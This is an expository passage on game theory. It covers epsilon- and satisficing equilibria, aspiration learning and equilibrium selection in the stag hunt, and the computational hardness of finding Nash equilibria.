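Allowing good enough replies also undermines the theories of global games and lost emails, which reduce the number of equilibria by changing the game slightly. Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, prove that any equilibrium of the original game survives every such change if players can be very slightly less than optimal. In the email game, for example, exact optimisers never invest when a good day is worth 0.4. Suppose Adam invests on every good day and Ben invests whenever he hears from Adam. Ben's replies are all optimal. Adam makes a mistake only when his first message goes unanswered, which happens on 2 per cent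 of good days, and he loses about 0.1 each time. As half of all days are good, his average loss is 0.001. Players who tolerate a loss that small can therefore invest, contrary to Rubinstein's conclusion.

The timing of the test matters here too. When Adam gets no reply, he could gain 0.1 by staying out. If every player must be within 0.05 of his best payoff after seeing his messages, and nobody randomises, the chain of reasoning starts again and both stay out. Jackson and colleagues have a version of their theorem for players who already have their private information, but it requires beliefs in the changed game to be close to the original ones in a stronger sense.

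### Fixed standards and trade-offs

Being within ε of the best reply is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reply to give a player enough. Satisfaction equilibrium uses a standard of the kind Simon had in mind. Each player has a condition to meet, such as an aspiration level, and an outcome is an equilibrium if every player meets his condition, given what the others do. The computer scientists Ross and Chaib-draa introduced the term in 2006, and engineers have since applied it to networks of radio devices that each need a certain quality of service.

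If both players in the prisoner's dilemma above aspire to 2, the only satisfaction equilibrium is for both to cooperate, although each could get 3 by defecting. If one aspires to 3, he is satisfied only when the other gets −1. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, call the outcomes that meet everyone's aspiration level the mutually satisficing set, and note that it may be empty.

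Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, object that aspiration levels are arbitrary. If a player sets his level too low, he gives up payoffs needlessly, and if he sets it too high, no option will meet it. To choose a sensible level, he would have to find out how much he could get, which is the search that satisficing was meant to avoid. In a game, what satisfies one player may also depend on what satisfies the other.

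One proposal is to compare each option's advantages with its own disadvantages. A player spreads one unit of "selectability" over the options according to how well each serves the player's goal, and one unit of "rejectability" according to each option's disadvantages. An option is satisficing if its selectability is at least b times its rejectability, where b is called boldness. An option is a satisficing equilibrium only if no other option is better on one of these measures without being worse on the other.

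In a game, the units can cover joint outcomes and take the other player's interests into account. Stirling and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma in which the suspects can confess or stonewall, with selectability for a short sentence of one's own and rejectability for a long total sentence. Two numbers describe the pair's attitudes: how strongly they reject joint stonewalling, and how strongly they reject joint confession. If these are 0.1 and 0.4, the figures are:

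| Outcome | Selectability | Rejectability |
|---|---|---|
| Both stonewall | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Only the first stonewalls | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only the second stonewalls | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both confess | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When b is 1, two outcomes are good enough for the pair: both suspects stonewall, or both confess. They therefore need a tie-breaker. If each suspect instead adds up the figures separately for each of his two actions, stonewalling is good enough (0.4 against 0.35) and confessing is not (0.6 against 0.65). If their rejection figure for joint confession had been 0.3, each would have confessed.

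The main difference from satisfaction equilibrium is that Stirling's players compare the good and bad sides of the same option, rather than comparing a payoff with a fixed requirement. The standard is still arbitrary, because the suspects' choice depends on the two attitude numbers and on b, and deciding what those should be is no easier than setting an aspiration level.

Individual and joint judgements can also conflict. In another of Stirling and colleagues' examples, each player finds only his first action good enough, but as a pair they find an outcome good enough only if exactly one of them takes his first action. Lowering b from 1 to 0.933 makes it acceptable to the pair for both to take their first actions as well. Stirling and colleagues use the size of that reduction to measure how much the players have to compromise.

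### Replies among the k best

*Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025, revised 2026) defines good enough by rank. Each player has a number k, which may differ between players, and an outcome is a k-satisficing equilibrium if each player's action is among their k best replies to the others' actions. If k is 1 for every player, this is a pure Nash equilibrium. Players don't need to know how much better one reply is than another.

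The starting point is a result by Salvador Barberà and co-authors about people choosing alone. Many models of limited rationality, including Simon's aspiration levels, are indistinguishable in choice data from picking one of the top k options. For example, someone who overlooks one of his ten options and takes the best of the other nine always gets his best or second-best option.

One of their applications is a game that Arad and Rubinstein (2012) devised in *The 11-20 Money Request Game*. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The best reply to 20 is 19, which pays 39. The best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20. Because the best replies cycle, the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

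Asking for 20 is the second-best reply to almost everything, because it pays more than any other request that misses the bonus. Two players who both ask for 20 are each making their second-best reply. As k rises, more pairs of requests qualify:

| k for both players | Pairs of requests that qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Two 20s; 20 and 19 |
| 3 | Also two 19s; 20 and 18; 19 and 18 |
| 4 | Also two 18s; 17 with 18, 19 or 20 |

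The game has a mixed Nash equilibrium. In it, a request for 19 must earn 20 on average, the same as a request for 20, so the other player must ask for 20 with a chance of 5 per cent. The same calculation for lower requests gives chances of 10 per cent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17, and 25 each for 16 and 15. Only half of all requests should then be between 17 and 20. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, at least four subjects in five chose a number in that range. Pradelski and Tarbush present this as a good fit for k = 4.

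It's less impressive as evidence for satisficing. The theory didn't predict that k would be 4, and at k = 2 it allows only 19 and 20. Arad and Rubinstein also explain the same numbers differently. A player might start from the obvious request, 20, and think one step ahead to 19, two steps to 18 or three to 17. They found that almost nobody went beyond three steps. An optimiser who correctly guessed how the other subjects would play would also have preferred 17, 18 or 19 to 20, since each paid more on average.

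Pradelski and Tarbush designed another game, the Halving game, to tell the two explanations apart. Players request 1 to 10 marbles and normally get what they ask for. But if one player asks for half of the other's request, rounded down, he gets 11 and the other gets nothing. And if one asks for 1 and the other asks for more than 5, the first gets 1 and the second gets only 4. With k = 2, the only equilibrium is for both to request 10. A player who thinks two or more steps ahead requests 5 or less, whatever request he starts from.

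Pradelski and Tarbush also give a general test. It requires observing players choose from different sets of actions while the other players' actions stay the same. If a player faces the same three actions several times and takes each of them at least once, one of those choices must have been his third best, so k can't be 2. A computer can check large data sets this way and find the smallest k that fits. However, they say that suitable data are lacking, so the fit with existing experiments remains suggestive.

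### When such equilibria exist

Their main theorem concerns games with many players. In a game drawn at random, each player's ranking of his replies is equally likely to be any order. With ten players and three actions each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible outcomes, and each has a 1 in 59,049 chance that everybody is making a best reply. The game therefore has one pure Nash equilibrium on average, and the same is true for any number of players and actions. Some games have several, however, and others have none. In large random games the number of equilibria follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The chance of none is 1/e, or about 37 per cent, so about 63 per cent of these games have at least one pure Nash equilibrium.

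If any one of the n players, but only one, may make a second-best reply, the average number of outcomes that qualify as equilibria rises from 1 to n + 1, and the chance that there are none falls to roughly e^−(n+1). Almost every large game therefore has an equilibrium of this kind. If we instead name that player in advance, the average is only 2, and 86 per cent of large games have such an equilibrium.

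The game does have to be large. For 25 players with three actions each, the error bound in Pradelski and Tarbush's proof is about 3 per cent, but for ten players it is too wide to guarantee anything. Real games also aren't drawn at random. The stag hunt already has two pure Nash equilibria, so a theorem that supplies one where there was none doesn't help the hunters choose between them.

Some games have no equilibrium even when players are very easily satisfied. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each hold up 0, 1 or 2 fingers. They divide the total by 3, and Ann pays a fine if the remainder is 0, Ben if it is 1 and Cleo if it is 2. Someone always pays, and that player could have avoided the fine by choosing either of the other two numbers. The players therefore can't all be satisfied, even if each only wants to avoid their worst reply. Pradelski and Tarbush found exactly when such games can occur.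 With two players and ten actions each, some games have no equilibrium at k = 5, but every game has one at k = 6. They also prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the players' rankings of their replies are close enough to one common ranking of the outcomes.

Pradelski and Tarbush also study the concept's precision, the share of outcomes it rules out, because a concept that accepts nearly every outcome would easily have an equilibrium but be uninformative. Suppose players only avoid their worst replies. If the player with the fewest actions has m of them, this rules out at least 1/m of the outcomes, and in some games exactly 1/m. With many players it usually rules out far more, because in any given outcome at least one player is likely to be making his worst reply. In a random game with ten players and three actions each, only 1.7 per cent of outcomes survive on average.

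That small percentage still amounts to 1,024 equilibria, compared with an average of one pure Nash equilibrium. In general, the average number of k-satisficing equilibria is the product of the players' values of k. Ruling out 98 per cent of the outcomes is little help to ten players who all have to arrive at the same equilibrium.

### Which equilibria remain in the stag hunt

Relaxing the best-reply requirement can add equilibria but never removes any, because a best reply is always within ε of the best and among the top k. In the original stag hunt, both players hunting stag and both hunting hare therefore remain equilibria for any ε and k.

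If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter could gain 3 by switching and the hare hunter could gain 1. The mismatch becomes an epsilon-equilibrium once ε reaches 3, and every outcome is then acceptable. A much smaller ε is enough to accept everything between the two original equilibria if both hunters choose stag with the same probability, q. The most that either could gain by changing is 9/16, which happens when q is 3/8. Any q from 0 to 1 is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium when ε is 9/16, about a seventh of the value of a shared stag. The rank version is even less help, since each hunter has only two actions and k = 2 therefore excludes nothing.

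The traveller's dilemma, a game by the economist Kaushik Basu, has the opposite starting point. Two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical lost antiques. If the claims match, the airline pays them. Otherwise it pays both travellers the lower claim, plus $2 for the one who made it and minus $2 for the other. Each wants to undercut the other by a dollar, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2, but people in experiments mostly make high claims. At k = 2, every pair of equal claims is an equilibrium, from $2 each to $100 each. Pradelski and Tarbush accept that predicting what people do would also require a theory of how they select among equilibria.

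Their concept can't supply one for a deeper reason. They show that k-satisficing equilibrium is the only solution concept that meets three conditions. First, a person choosing alone may pick any of his top k options. Second, if an outcome is a solution and we hold some players to their parts in it, the remaining players' parts are a solution of the smaller game. Third, and conversely, if an outcome gives a solution of every such smaller game, it is a solution of the whole game. With k at 1, hare is the best choice for either hunter when the other is held to hare, so the third condition makes the hare equilibrium a solution. The same reasoning applies to stag. Any rule that picks only one of them, whether payoff dominance or risk dominance, must break one of the conditions.

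A fixed aspiration level works differently, because it can rule out a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both hunters require an average payoff of at least 3.5. If nobody randomises, sharing a stag is then the only satisfaction equilibrium, since a hare yields only 3. The same holds for any level above 3 and up to 4, so the hunters can solve their selection problem by setting their aspirations in that range. At a level of 3, both taking hare would also be satisfactory, and above 4 no outcome would be.

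They may not know where that limit is. If the stag's true average is 3.4, a standard of 3.5 leaves them with no satisfaction equilibrium. For such cases, some engineers also count an outcome as an equilibrium when no dissatisfied player can reach his standard by himself. This brings the hare equilibrium back even if the stag averages 4, because a hunter can't get 3.5 while his partner takes hare. He would have to try stag and hope that his partner does the same, so the result depends on how dissatisfied players experiment and learn.

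A standard of exactly 3 also causes a problem in versions of satisfaction equilibrium that let players prefer whichever satisfying action takes the least effort. If hunting hare takes less effort than hunting stag, a hunter content with 3 would leave a shared stag for a hare, and only the hare equilibrium would remain.

All this assumes that a player can rank his replies, which requires a way to rank distributions when payoffs are uncertain. Suppose a hunter is sure that his partner will hunt stag. Sharing the stag is worth 8 or 0 with equal chances, taking a hare is worth 3, and picking berries is worth 2. His two best replies are stag and hare if he ranks them by average payoff, but hare and berries if he ranks them by the payoff he can count on with 90 per cent confidence. With k at 2, sharing the stag is therefore an equilibrium if both hunters use averages, but not if either uses the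 payoff he can count on.

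## Satisficing as a way of learning which equilibrium to play

Two hunters who go out together every day can react to what happened last time instead of working out in advance which equilibrium to expect. The equilibrium they reach then depends on how they react. Some simple satisficing rules lead players to hunt stag together in games where players who choose best replies end up hunting hare.

### Best replies with occasional mistakes

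The benchmark models come from two 1993 papers, one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and the other by Peyton Young. Players usually choose a best reply to what others have been doing, but they keep making occasional mistakes, so the population never settles permanently. Game theorists call an outcome stochastically stable if such a process spends almost all its time there in the long run when mistakes are very rare. In a two-by-two coordination game, the stochastically stable outcome is generally the risk-dominant equilibrium, which global games also select.

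Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, show how to count the mistakes. Suppose 100 hunters meet in random pairs, and one hunter at a time reconsiders what to hunt. In the original stag hunt, stag is a best reply only if at least 75 of them hunt it. If everyone hunts hare, 75 hunters must try stag by mistake before stag is as good as hare, but if everyone hunts stag, 25 mistakes make hare as good as stag. When each mistake has a small probability e, the probability of 75 mistakes is roughly e⁷⁵ and the probability of 25 is roughly e²⁵. As e shrinks, 75 mistakes become much rarer relative to 25, so the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

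Young's players look at a sample of past play instead. A hunter who checks eight recent hunts hunts stag only if he sees at least six stags. Leaving the hare equilibrium then takes six mistakes, while leaving the stag equilibrium takes two.

The long run can be very long. If each decision has a 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, the 100 hunters would make more than 10²⁷ decisions, on average, before leaving even the stag equilibrium. For a population this large, the starting point matters far more than which equilibrium is stochastically stable.

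### An aspiration rule, step by step

An aspiration learner needs to know much less than a best-replier. He doesn't have to know the payoff table or see what his partner did. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, studied this rule:

1. Take an action and note the payoff, u.
2. Compare u with the aspiration level, a. If u is at least a, repeat the action. If it is lower, repeat the action with probability 1 − c(a − u), or with a small minimum probability h if that is higher. Otherwise switch to another action at random.
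3. Move the aspiration level a small fraction, s, of the way towards u. On rare occasions, also shift it up or down by a small random amount.

They illustrate coordination with a standard stag hunt, except that a lone hare hunter gets 2 instead of 3. Hare is still risk-dominant, because a player loses 3 by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium and only 2 by deviating alone from the stag equilibrium.

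Suppose c is 0.5, h is 0.1 and s is 0.05. Adam and Ben have been hunting hare for a long time, so both levels are 3, until a random shift raises Adam's to 3.05. This is one way the next few hunts might go:

| Hunt | Adam | Ben | Levels (Adam, Ben) | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hare, gets 3 | hare, gets 3 | 3.05, 3.00 | Only Adam switches (chance 2.5%) |
| 2 | stag, gets 0 | hare, gets 2 | 3.05, 3.00 | Both switch (45%) |
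| 3 | hare, gets 2 | stag, gets 0 | 2.90, 2.95 | Only Adam switches (4.5%) |
| 4 | stag, gets 4 | stag, gets 4 | 2.85, 2.80 | Both stay |

Adam and Ben now keep hunting stag, and after another fifty hunts both levels are above 3.9. Most disturbances end with both hunting hare again. After the second hunt, for example, there is also a 45 per cent chance that Adam goes back to hare while Ben keeps hunting hare, and both are then content with 3 again. But the random shifts continue, and eventually one of them leads both to hunt stag.

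Moving from stag to hare is much harder. Suppose a shift breaks up a stag-hunting pair whose levels are near 4. If both end up hunting hare, each gets about 1 less than he hopes for and has roughly an even chance of switching. They keep searching until they find stag again or their levels fall to 3. With s at 0.05 they have only about ten hunts before hare satisfies them, but with s at 0.005 they have about a hundred, which makes a return to stag almost certain. Chasparis and colleagues proved that if the random shifts are small and very rare, the share of time players spend at the payoff-dominant outcome approaches 1 as s shrinks.

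Their proof requires that when one player leaves the worse equilibrium, the other suffers too. The original stag hunt doesn't meet this condition. If Adam tries stag, Ben still gets 3 from his hare and has no reason to change, so Adam goes hungry and soon gives up. The theorem therefore depends on what a hare hunter gets when his partner hunts stag, even though that payoff seems unimportant.

Earlier results covered two players with two actions each. In 1997 Amit Pazgal showed that satisficing players almost always reach the best outcome in games of mutual interest if they start with high enough aspirations. Rajeeva Karandikar and co-authors added the random shifts a year later, so that players who start with low aspirations can also escape a poor outcome. Chasparis and colleagues extended that model to more players and actions, and corrected a mistake in its proof. They also simulated six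 radio devices that choose which neighbours to receive from. Each device gains 1 for every other device whose signal reaches it, directly or through others, and loses 1/8 per link. The devices eventually spent nearly all their time in the most efficient network, a ring in which each device has one link, and their aspiration levels settled at 4.875, each device's payoff in that network.

The rule can also help when players prefer different outcomes. When two users compete for a radio channel, each wants to be the one who transmits. Chasparis and colleagues proved that in symmetric games like this, the players get their preferred outcomes equally often in the long run.

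### Noisy payoffs

All this assumes that the same actions always bring the same payoffs. Suppose instead that a shared stag is worth 5 or 3 with equal chances, and both hunters have levels near 4. When the stag is worth 3, each hunter gets 1 less than he hopes for and leaves with probability 1/2, so the chance that at least one leaves is 3/4. The partnership then lasts fewer than three hunts on average. A hare is always worth 3, so two hunters who have learned to expect 3 are never disappointed, and with payoffs like these the rule favours the worse equilibrium.

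The effect is different if hare is also unreliable. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson's *Muddling Through* (1997) studies players whose mistakes come from learning. A player drops an action when its latest payoff falls short of his aspiration level, and usually copies somebody else. Bad luck is more likely to cause disappointment where payoffs are low, so players leave a poor equilibrium more often than a good one. In the best-reply model, by contrast, mistakes are equally common everywhere.

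The aspiration level can change which equilibrium a population reaches. Suppose every payoff in the original stag hunt varies around its stated value with a standard deviation of 0.5, and disappointed hunters copy another hunter at random, very rarely picking for themselves. If the aspiration level is 3, hare hunters are disappointed half the time and hunters who share a stag only about 2 per cent of the time, so a large population spends almost all its time hunting stag. If the level is 2, hare hunters are disappointed only about 2 per cent of the time, while a lone stag hunter is still nearly always disappointed, so the population ends up hunting hare. Binmore and Samuelson likewise found conditions that favour each equilibrium.

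Engineers have another reason to care about noise, since measurements from real equipment always contain some. One earlier solution was for all players to keep their actions fixed for a while and average what they receive, but this requires them to agree on the timing. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, proposed a rule that doesn't need such an agreement. Each player keeps a probability for every action and adjusts it gradually. After choosing an action that had probability x, he raises the probability to

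x + s × f × (1 − x).

If the payoff u meets the aspiration level a, then f equals u. Otherwise, f is the larger of u − z(a − u) and a small minimum h. The aspiration level changes more slowly than the probabilities.

Suppose a hunter is equally likely to choose stag or hare and has an aspiration level of 4.5, with s at 0.06, z at 30 and h at 0.04. If he chooses stag and gets 5, his probability of choosing stag rises from 0.5 to 0.65. If he is unlucky and gets only 4.4, it still rises to 0.54. If he chooses hare and gets 4, his probability of choosing hare rises only to 0.501. A slightly unlucky day therefore slows his learning but doesn't make him less likely to choose stag.

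Chasparis assumed that all payoffs are positive and that the noise is bounded and small. Players also sometimes choose at random. As these random choices become rare, the process spends almost all its time in states where each player keeps to one action and has an aspiration level that matches its payoff. This result doesn't identify which actions they choose.

A companion paper, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025), addresses that question for games in which players can always reach a pure Nash equilibrium through a series of individual improvements. In the limit of small steps and small noise, only pure equilibria are stochastically stable. In two-by-two coordination games where one equilibrium is better for both players, that payoff-dominant equilibrium is the stable one, even if the other is risk-dominant.

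Chasparis simulated a stag hunt that pays 5 each for a shared stag and 4 each for hare, with 3 for a lone hare hunter and 1 for a lone stag hunter. Without aspirations, a hunter who switches away from a shared stag gets 3 and becomes more likely to do so again. One who switches away from hare gets only 1, so the increase is much smaller. Pairs therefore leave stag more easily than hare. With aspirations, both payoffs fall well short of what the hunters expect, so neither switch has much effect on future choices. The time spent at each equilibrium then depends on how easily a mismatched pair moves to it, and the higher payoff of 5 makes stag easier to reach. As the simulations grew longer, the share of time on stag approached 1 with aspirations but stayed small without them.

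This result is more general than the 2011 theorem in that it doesn't require a lone hare hunter to suffer. It covers the original stag hunt if we add 1 to every payoff to make them all positive. But it requires the noise to become vanishingly small, so it doesn't apply to a stag worth 5 or 3, let alone one worth 8 or 0.

### Learning from a few trials

A newcomer who knows nothing about a game except what actions he can take might try each one and keep whichever worked best. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, built an equilibrium concept on this procedure. The population is in equilibrium if, for each action, the probability that a newcomer picks it equals the share of people already using it.

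In the original stag hunt, a newcomer who tries each action once gets 3 from hare and 4 from stag if his partner also hunts it. If 60 per cent of the population hunt stag, he therefore chooses stag with probability 0.6. His probability of choosing stag equals the share of stag hunters whatever that share is, so every mix of stag and hare hunters is an equilibrium, and the procedure does not select between the two conventions. Osborne and Rubinstein give an example with the same structure.

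More careful newcomers make things worse. If each tries both actions twice and compares the averages, he chooses stag only if both of his partners hunted stag when he did. If 90 per cent of one generation hunt stag, only 81 per cent of the next do, then 66 per cent, then 43 per cent.

Uncertain payoffs also favour hunting hare. If a shared stag is worth 8 or 0 with equal chances, a newcomer who tries each action once picks stag half as often as his partners hunt it. If it is worth 5 or 3 with equal chances, he picks it three-quarters as often, assuming he breaks ties by tossing a coin. In both cases the only equilibrium is for everyone to hunt hare, although a shared stag is worth 4 on average.

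A newcomer who knows the payoffs may instead sample what other people do. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, studied people who observe k others, work out each action's payoff against them, and usually choose the action that looks better, more reliably when the apparent difference is larger. A hunter who observes three others finds stag worthwhile only if all three hunt it, since two out of three is below the threshold of 3/4. Osawa proved that if one action is a best reply whenever at least a fraction 1/k of others choose it, there is only one equilibrium. As people's choices become more precise, this equilibrium approaches the risk-dominant one, which in this game is hare. Learning from little information therefore doesn't favour payoff dominance in itself. In the aspiration models, stag has an advantage because players remember having done better.

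### Moving only when dissatisfied

A player may also respond to dissatisfaction by trying something that makes him worse off for a while. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, give an example where this helps. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
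|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Players who start at Middle and Centre and always switch to better replies cycle forever through the four lower-right cells. The column player could instead try Left, although it gives him 0. The row player then also gets 0, so both are dissatisfied and free to experiment. If the row player moves to Top while the column player stays at Left, each gets 9.

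Yongacoglu and colleagues call a sequence of moves a satisficing path if every player who is already making a best reply keeps the same strategy. "Satisfied" therefore has a stricter meaning here than in Simon's model, where a good enough payoff is sufficient. Players who aren't making a best reply are free to experiment, but some games with a pure equilibrium still have no satisficing path to it from certain starting points if players can't randomise.

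*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proves that in any finite game where players can randomise, there is a satisficing path from any starting point to some Nash equilibrium. Along the path it constructs, more and more players become dissatisfied, until they can jump to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, suppose both players show heads, so Ann wins and Bob loses. Bob switches to showing tails 60 per cent of the time. Ann would now do better with tails, and Bob would do better showing tails every time, so both are free to move straight to the equilibrium, in which each shows heads half the time.

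The players don't know where this equilibrium is, however, and a random search for it may take a long time. The theorem also doesn't help two hunters who are both hunting hare. Each is making a best reply, so neither is allowed to switch, even though both would do better hunting stag together.

### Learners who like risk

Best-repliers can also learn to hunt stag if they like risk enough. In the model of Mohammadi and colleagues, a player values an uncertain payoff at

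(1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × payoff)).

At β = 0 this is the ordinary average. A player with a positive β seeks risk, and one with a negative β avoids it. The risk comes from not knowing which partner he will meet, since the payoffs themselves are certain. For 100 hunters in the original stag hunt, the figures are:

| β | Share of stag hunters needed | Mistakes to leave hare | Mistakes to leave stag |
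|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.97 | 97 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 36 | 65 |

Stag becomes stochastically stable once β is above about 0.61. A hunter with that β is indifferent between a guaranteed payoff of 3 and an even chance of 4 or 0. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for any symmetric two-by-two coordination game where the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the maximin one, in which players choose the action with the best worst case. If the population is large enough, sufficiently risk-seeking learners end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium and sufficiently risk-averse ones at the maximin equilibrium.

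These learners are still optimisers, because ranking gambles by this formula is equivalent to maximising expected utility, with a utility function that curves upwards when β is positive. If we express the payoffs in those utilities, stag becomes risk-dominant at exactly the point where it becomes stochastically stable. The result therefore shows how attitudes to risk can change which equilibrium best-repliers select, while the benchmark's reasoning still holds. Selecting stag takes a strong taste for risk, though, and most hunters would presumably prefer a certain 3 to an even chance of 4 or nothing.

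### Long waits, low expectations and other players

Aspiration learners can also take a long time to reach the better equilibrium. If each hunter's level in the worked example shifts at random about once in a thousand hunts, by up to 0.05 either way, Adam and Ben will need roughly 50,000 hunts to get from hare to stag, or well over a century if they hunt every day. More frequent shifts would shorten the wait, but would also disturb the pair more often once they were hunting stag. Chasparis accepts that this may take too long for engineering systems, and suggests starting with large steps and making them smaller later. In the simulations, the players often first reached the better equilibrium quite early, though the share of total time they spent there took much longer to approach 1.

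With waits this long, starting aspirations matter in practice even when the theorems imply that they don't. If Adam and Ben begin by hunting hare with aspiration levels of 2.5, they are satisfied at once and keep hunting hare until a random shift disturbs them. If they begin with levels of 5, both start searching immediately. High starting aspirations are therefore useful, but a hunter who starts much too high will abandon one good partnership after another before his level comes down.

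The theorems also assume that everyone follows the same rule, but a player who understands how an aspiration learner adjusts can exploit one. Suppose two people divide $10 every day, and the responder has come to expect $5. The proposer lowers his offer by a cent a day. With s at 0.05 and c at 0.5, the responder's aspiration level stays about 20 cents above the offers, so he refuses no more than about one in ten. After 400 days he is accepting $1. A responder with a fixed standard of $4 would have started refusing on day 101.

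## Whether exact equilibria can be computed and reached

A player can find the pure equilibria of the stag hunt by checking four cells of a table, so optimising takes almost no effort there. Defenders of satisficing argue that in larger games nobody could work out an exact equilibrium in advance, and that players who learn from experience may never reach one. Mathematicians have since proved versions of both claims, though some of the results also count against satisficing.

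### Finding one equilibrium

Pure equilibria are easy to find in a complete payoff table, because a computer can check every cell, but many games have only mixed ones. In a two-player game, the probabilities are simple to work out once we know which actions each player uses. But if each player has 20 actions, there are about a million possible sets of actions per player, or about 10¹² pairs of sets to try. Adding one action for each player quadruples the number of pairs.

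Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because linear programming solves them quickly. For other two-player games, the standard Lemke-Howson algorithm moves from one combination of strategies to the next until it reaches an equilibrium, but the number of steps can be exponential in the size of the game.

Problems of this kind belong to a class called PPAD. One problem in the class can be pictured as a cave with 2¹⁰⁰ chambers joined by one-way passages. No chamber has more than one way in or more than one way out, and if you name a chamber, a guide tells you which ones come just before and just after it. You start in a chamber with a way out but no way in. The line of chambers that starts there can't go on forever or rejoin itself, so it must have another end. Your task is to find that end, or an end of any other line. You could get there by walking along the line, but that could take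 far too long because the line may have as many as 2¹⁰⁰ chambers.

*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) explains that a problem is PPAD-complete if it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. A fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Here "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that none does.

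Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with four or more players. They allowed a tiny error, because with three or more players the probabilities may be irrational numbers, which a computer can't write out in full. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), which they wrote with Shang-Hua Teng, gives the full account. It also shows that the problem remains PPAD-complete if the permitted error shrinks only as a power of 1/N, where N is the number of actions. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes the main idea. In the standard PPAD problem, we are given one end of a line in a huge network, and a program that computes each point's neighbours on its line, and must find another end. For any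 such program, we can design a two-player game in which every equilibrium carries out the program's calculations, so whoever finds an equilibrium has also found the end of a line.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a faster method for games where all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the players accept an epsilon-equilibrium with a fixed ε. It relies on the fact that an exact equilibrium must exist, even if nobody has found it. Suppose some actions are drawn at random from each player's mixed strategy in that equilibrium, and each player then chooses equally often among the actions drawn. Samples of a size proportional to (log N)/ε², where N is the number of actions available to each player, are large enough that every action earns almost the same against them as against the original strategies, so they form an epsilon-equilibrium.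 A computer can therefore find an epsilon-equilibrium by trying every pair of samples of that size, without knowing the exact equilibrium.

For a fixed ε, the running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like N to the power log N. With N = 1,024 actions and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10⁹ for N³ and 10³⁰⁸ for 2 to the power N. The method is much faster than an exponential one, but still far too slow for a game of this size.

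Aviad Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, gave evidence that nobody will improve much on the method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. (The email game is by a different Rubinstein.) He proved that if a hypothesis called ETH for PPAD is true, there is some fixed ε for which every method needs close to as much time as theirs. The hypothesis is that finding the end of a line takes time close to 2 to the power n, where n is the length of the guide's instructions. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showed that the dependence on ε is also close to unavoidable, so halving a small error makes the exponent roughly four times as large.

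Golowich also relied on a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which OpenAI proved in September 2026. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the original Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is about logic puzzles rather than games. Deng, Li and colleagues explain in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) that the refutation does not directly contradict ETH for PPAD, whose wording already allows for savings as small as those of the new algorithms. The refutation also has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

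Fast methods exist for larger errors. One guarantees two players an error of at most ½. Ann starts with any action, and Bob plays his best reply to it. Ann then tosses a coin to choose between her original action and her best reply to Bob's. Each player's action is a best reply to the other's at least half the time, and otherwise falls short by at most 1. Deng and colleagues report that the best fast method for two players now guarantees an error of at most about 0.31. On the stag hunt's scale of 0 to 4, that is a loss of up to about 1.24, which is more than a hunter loses by deserting a shared stag. The guarantees get weaker as the number of players grows.

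This weakening is probably unavoidable. Deng and colleagues proved that, if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD holds, then for every fixed ε below 1, the value at which any outcome would qualify, there is some number of players for which no fast method finds an ε-equilibrium.

### Finding the best equilibrium

Payoff dominance requires players to compare equilibria, and a game can have very many. Suppose two friends can meet at any of 20 places and get 1 each if they choose the same one. The game has 20 pure equilibria and more than a million mixed ones, because both friends may randomise equally over the same set of two or more places. The best equilibria are easy to spot in this game, but not in general.

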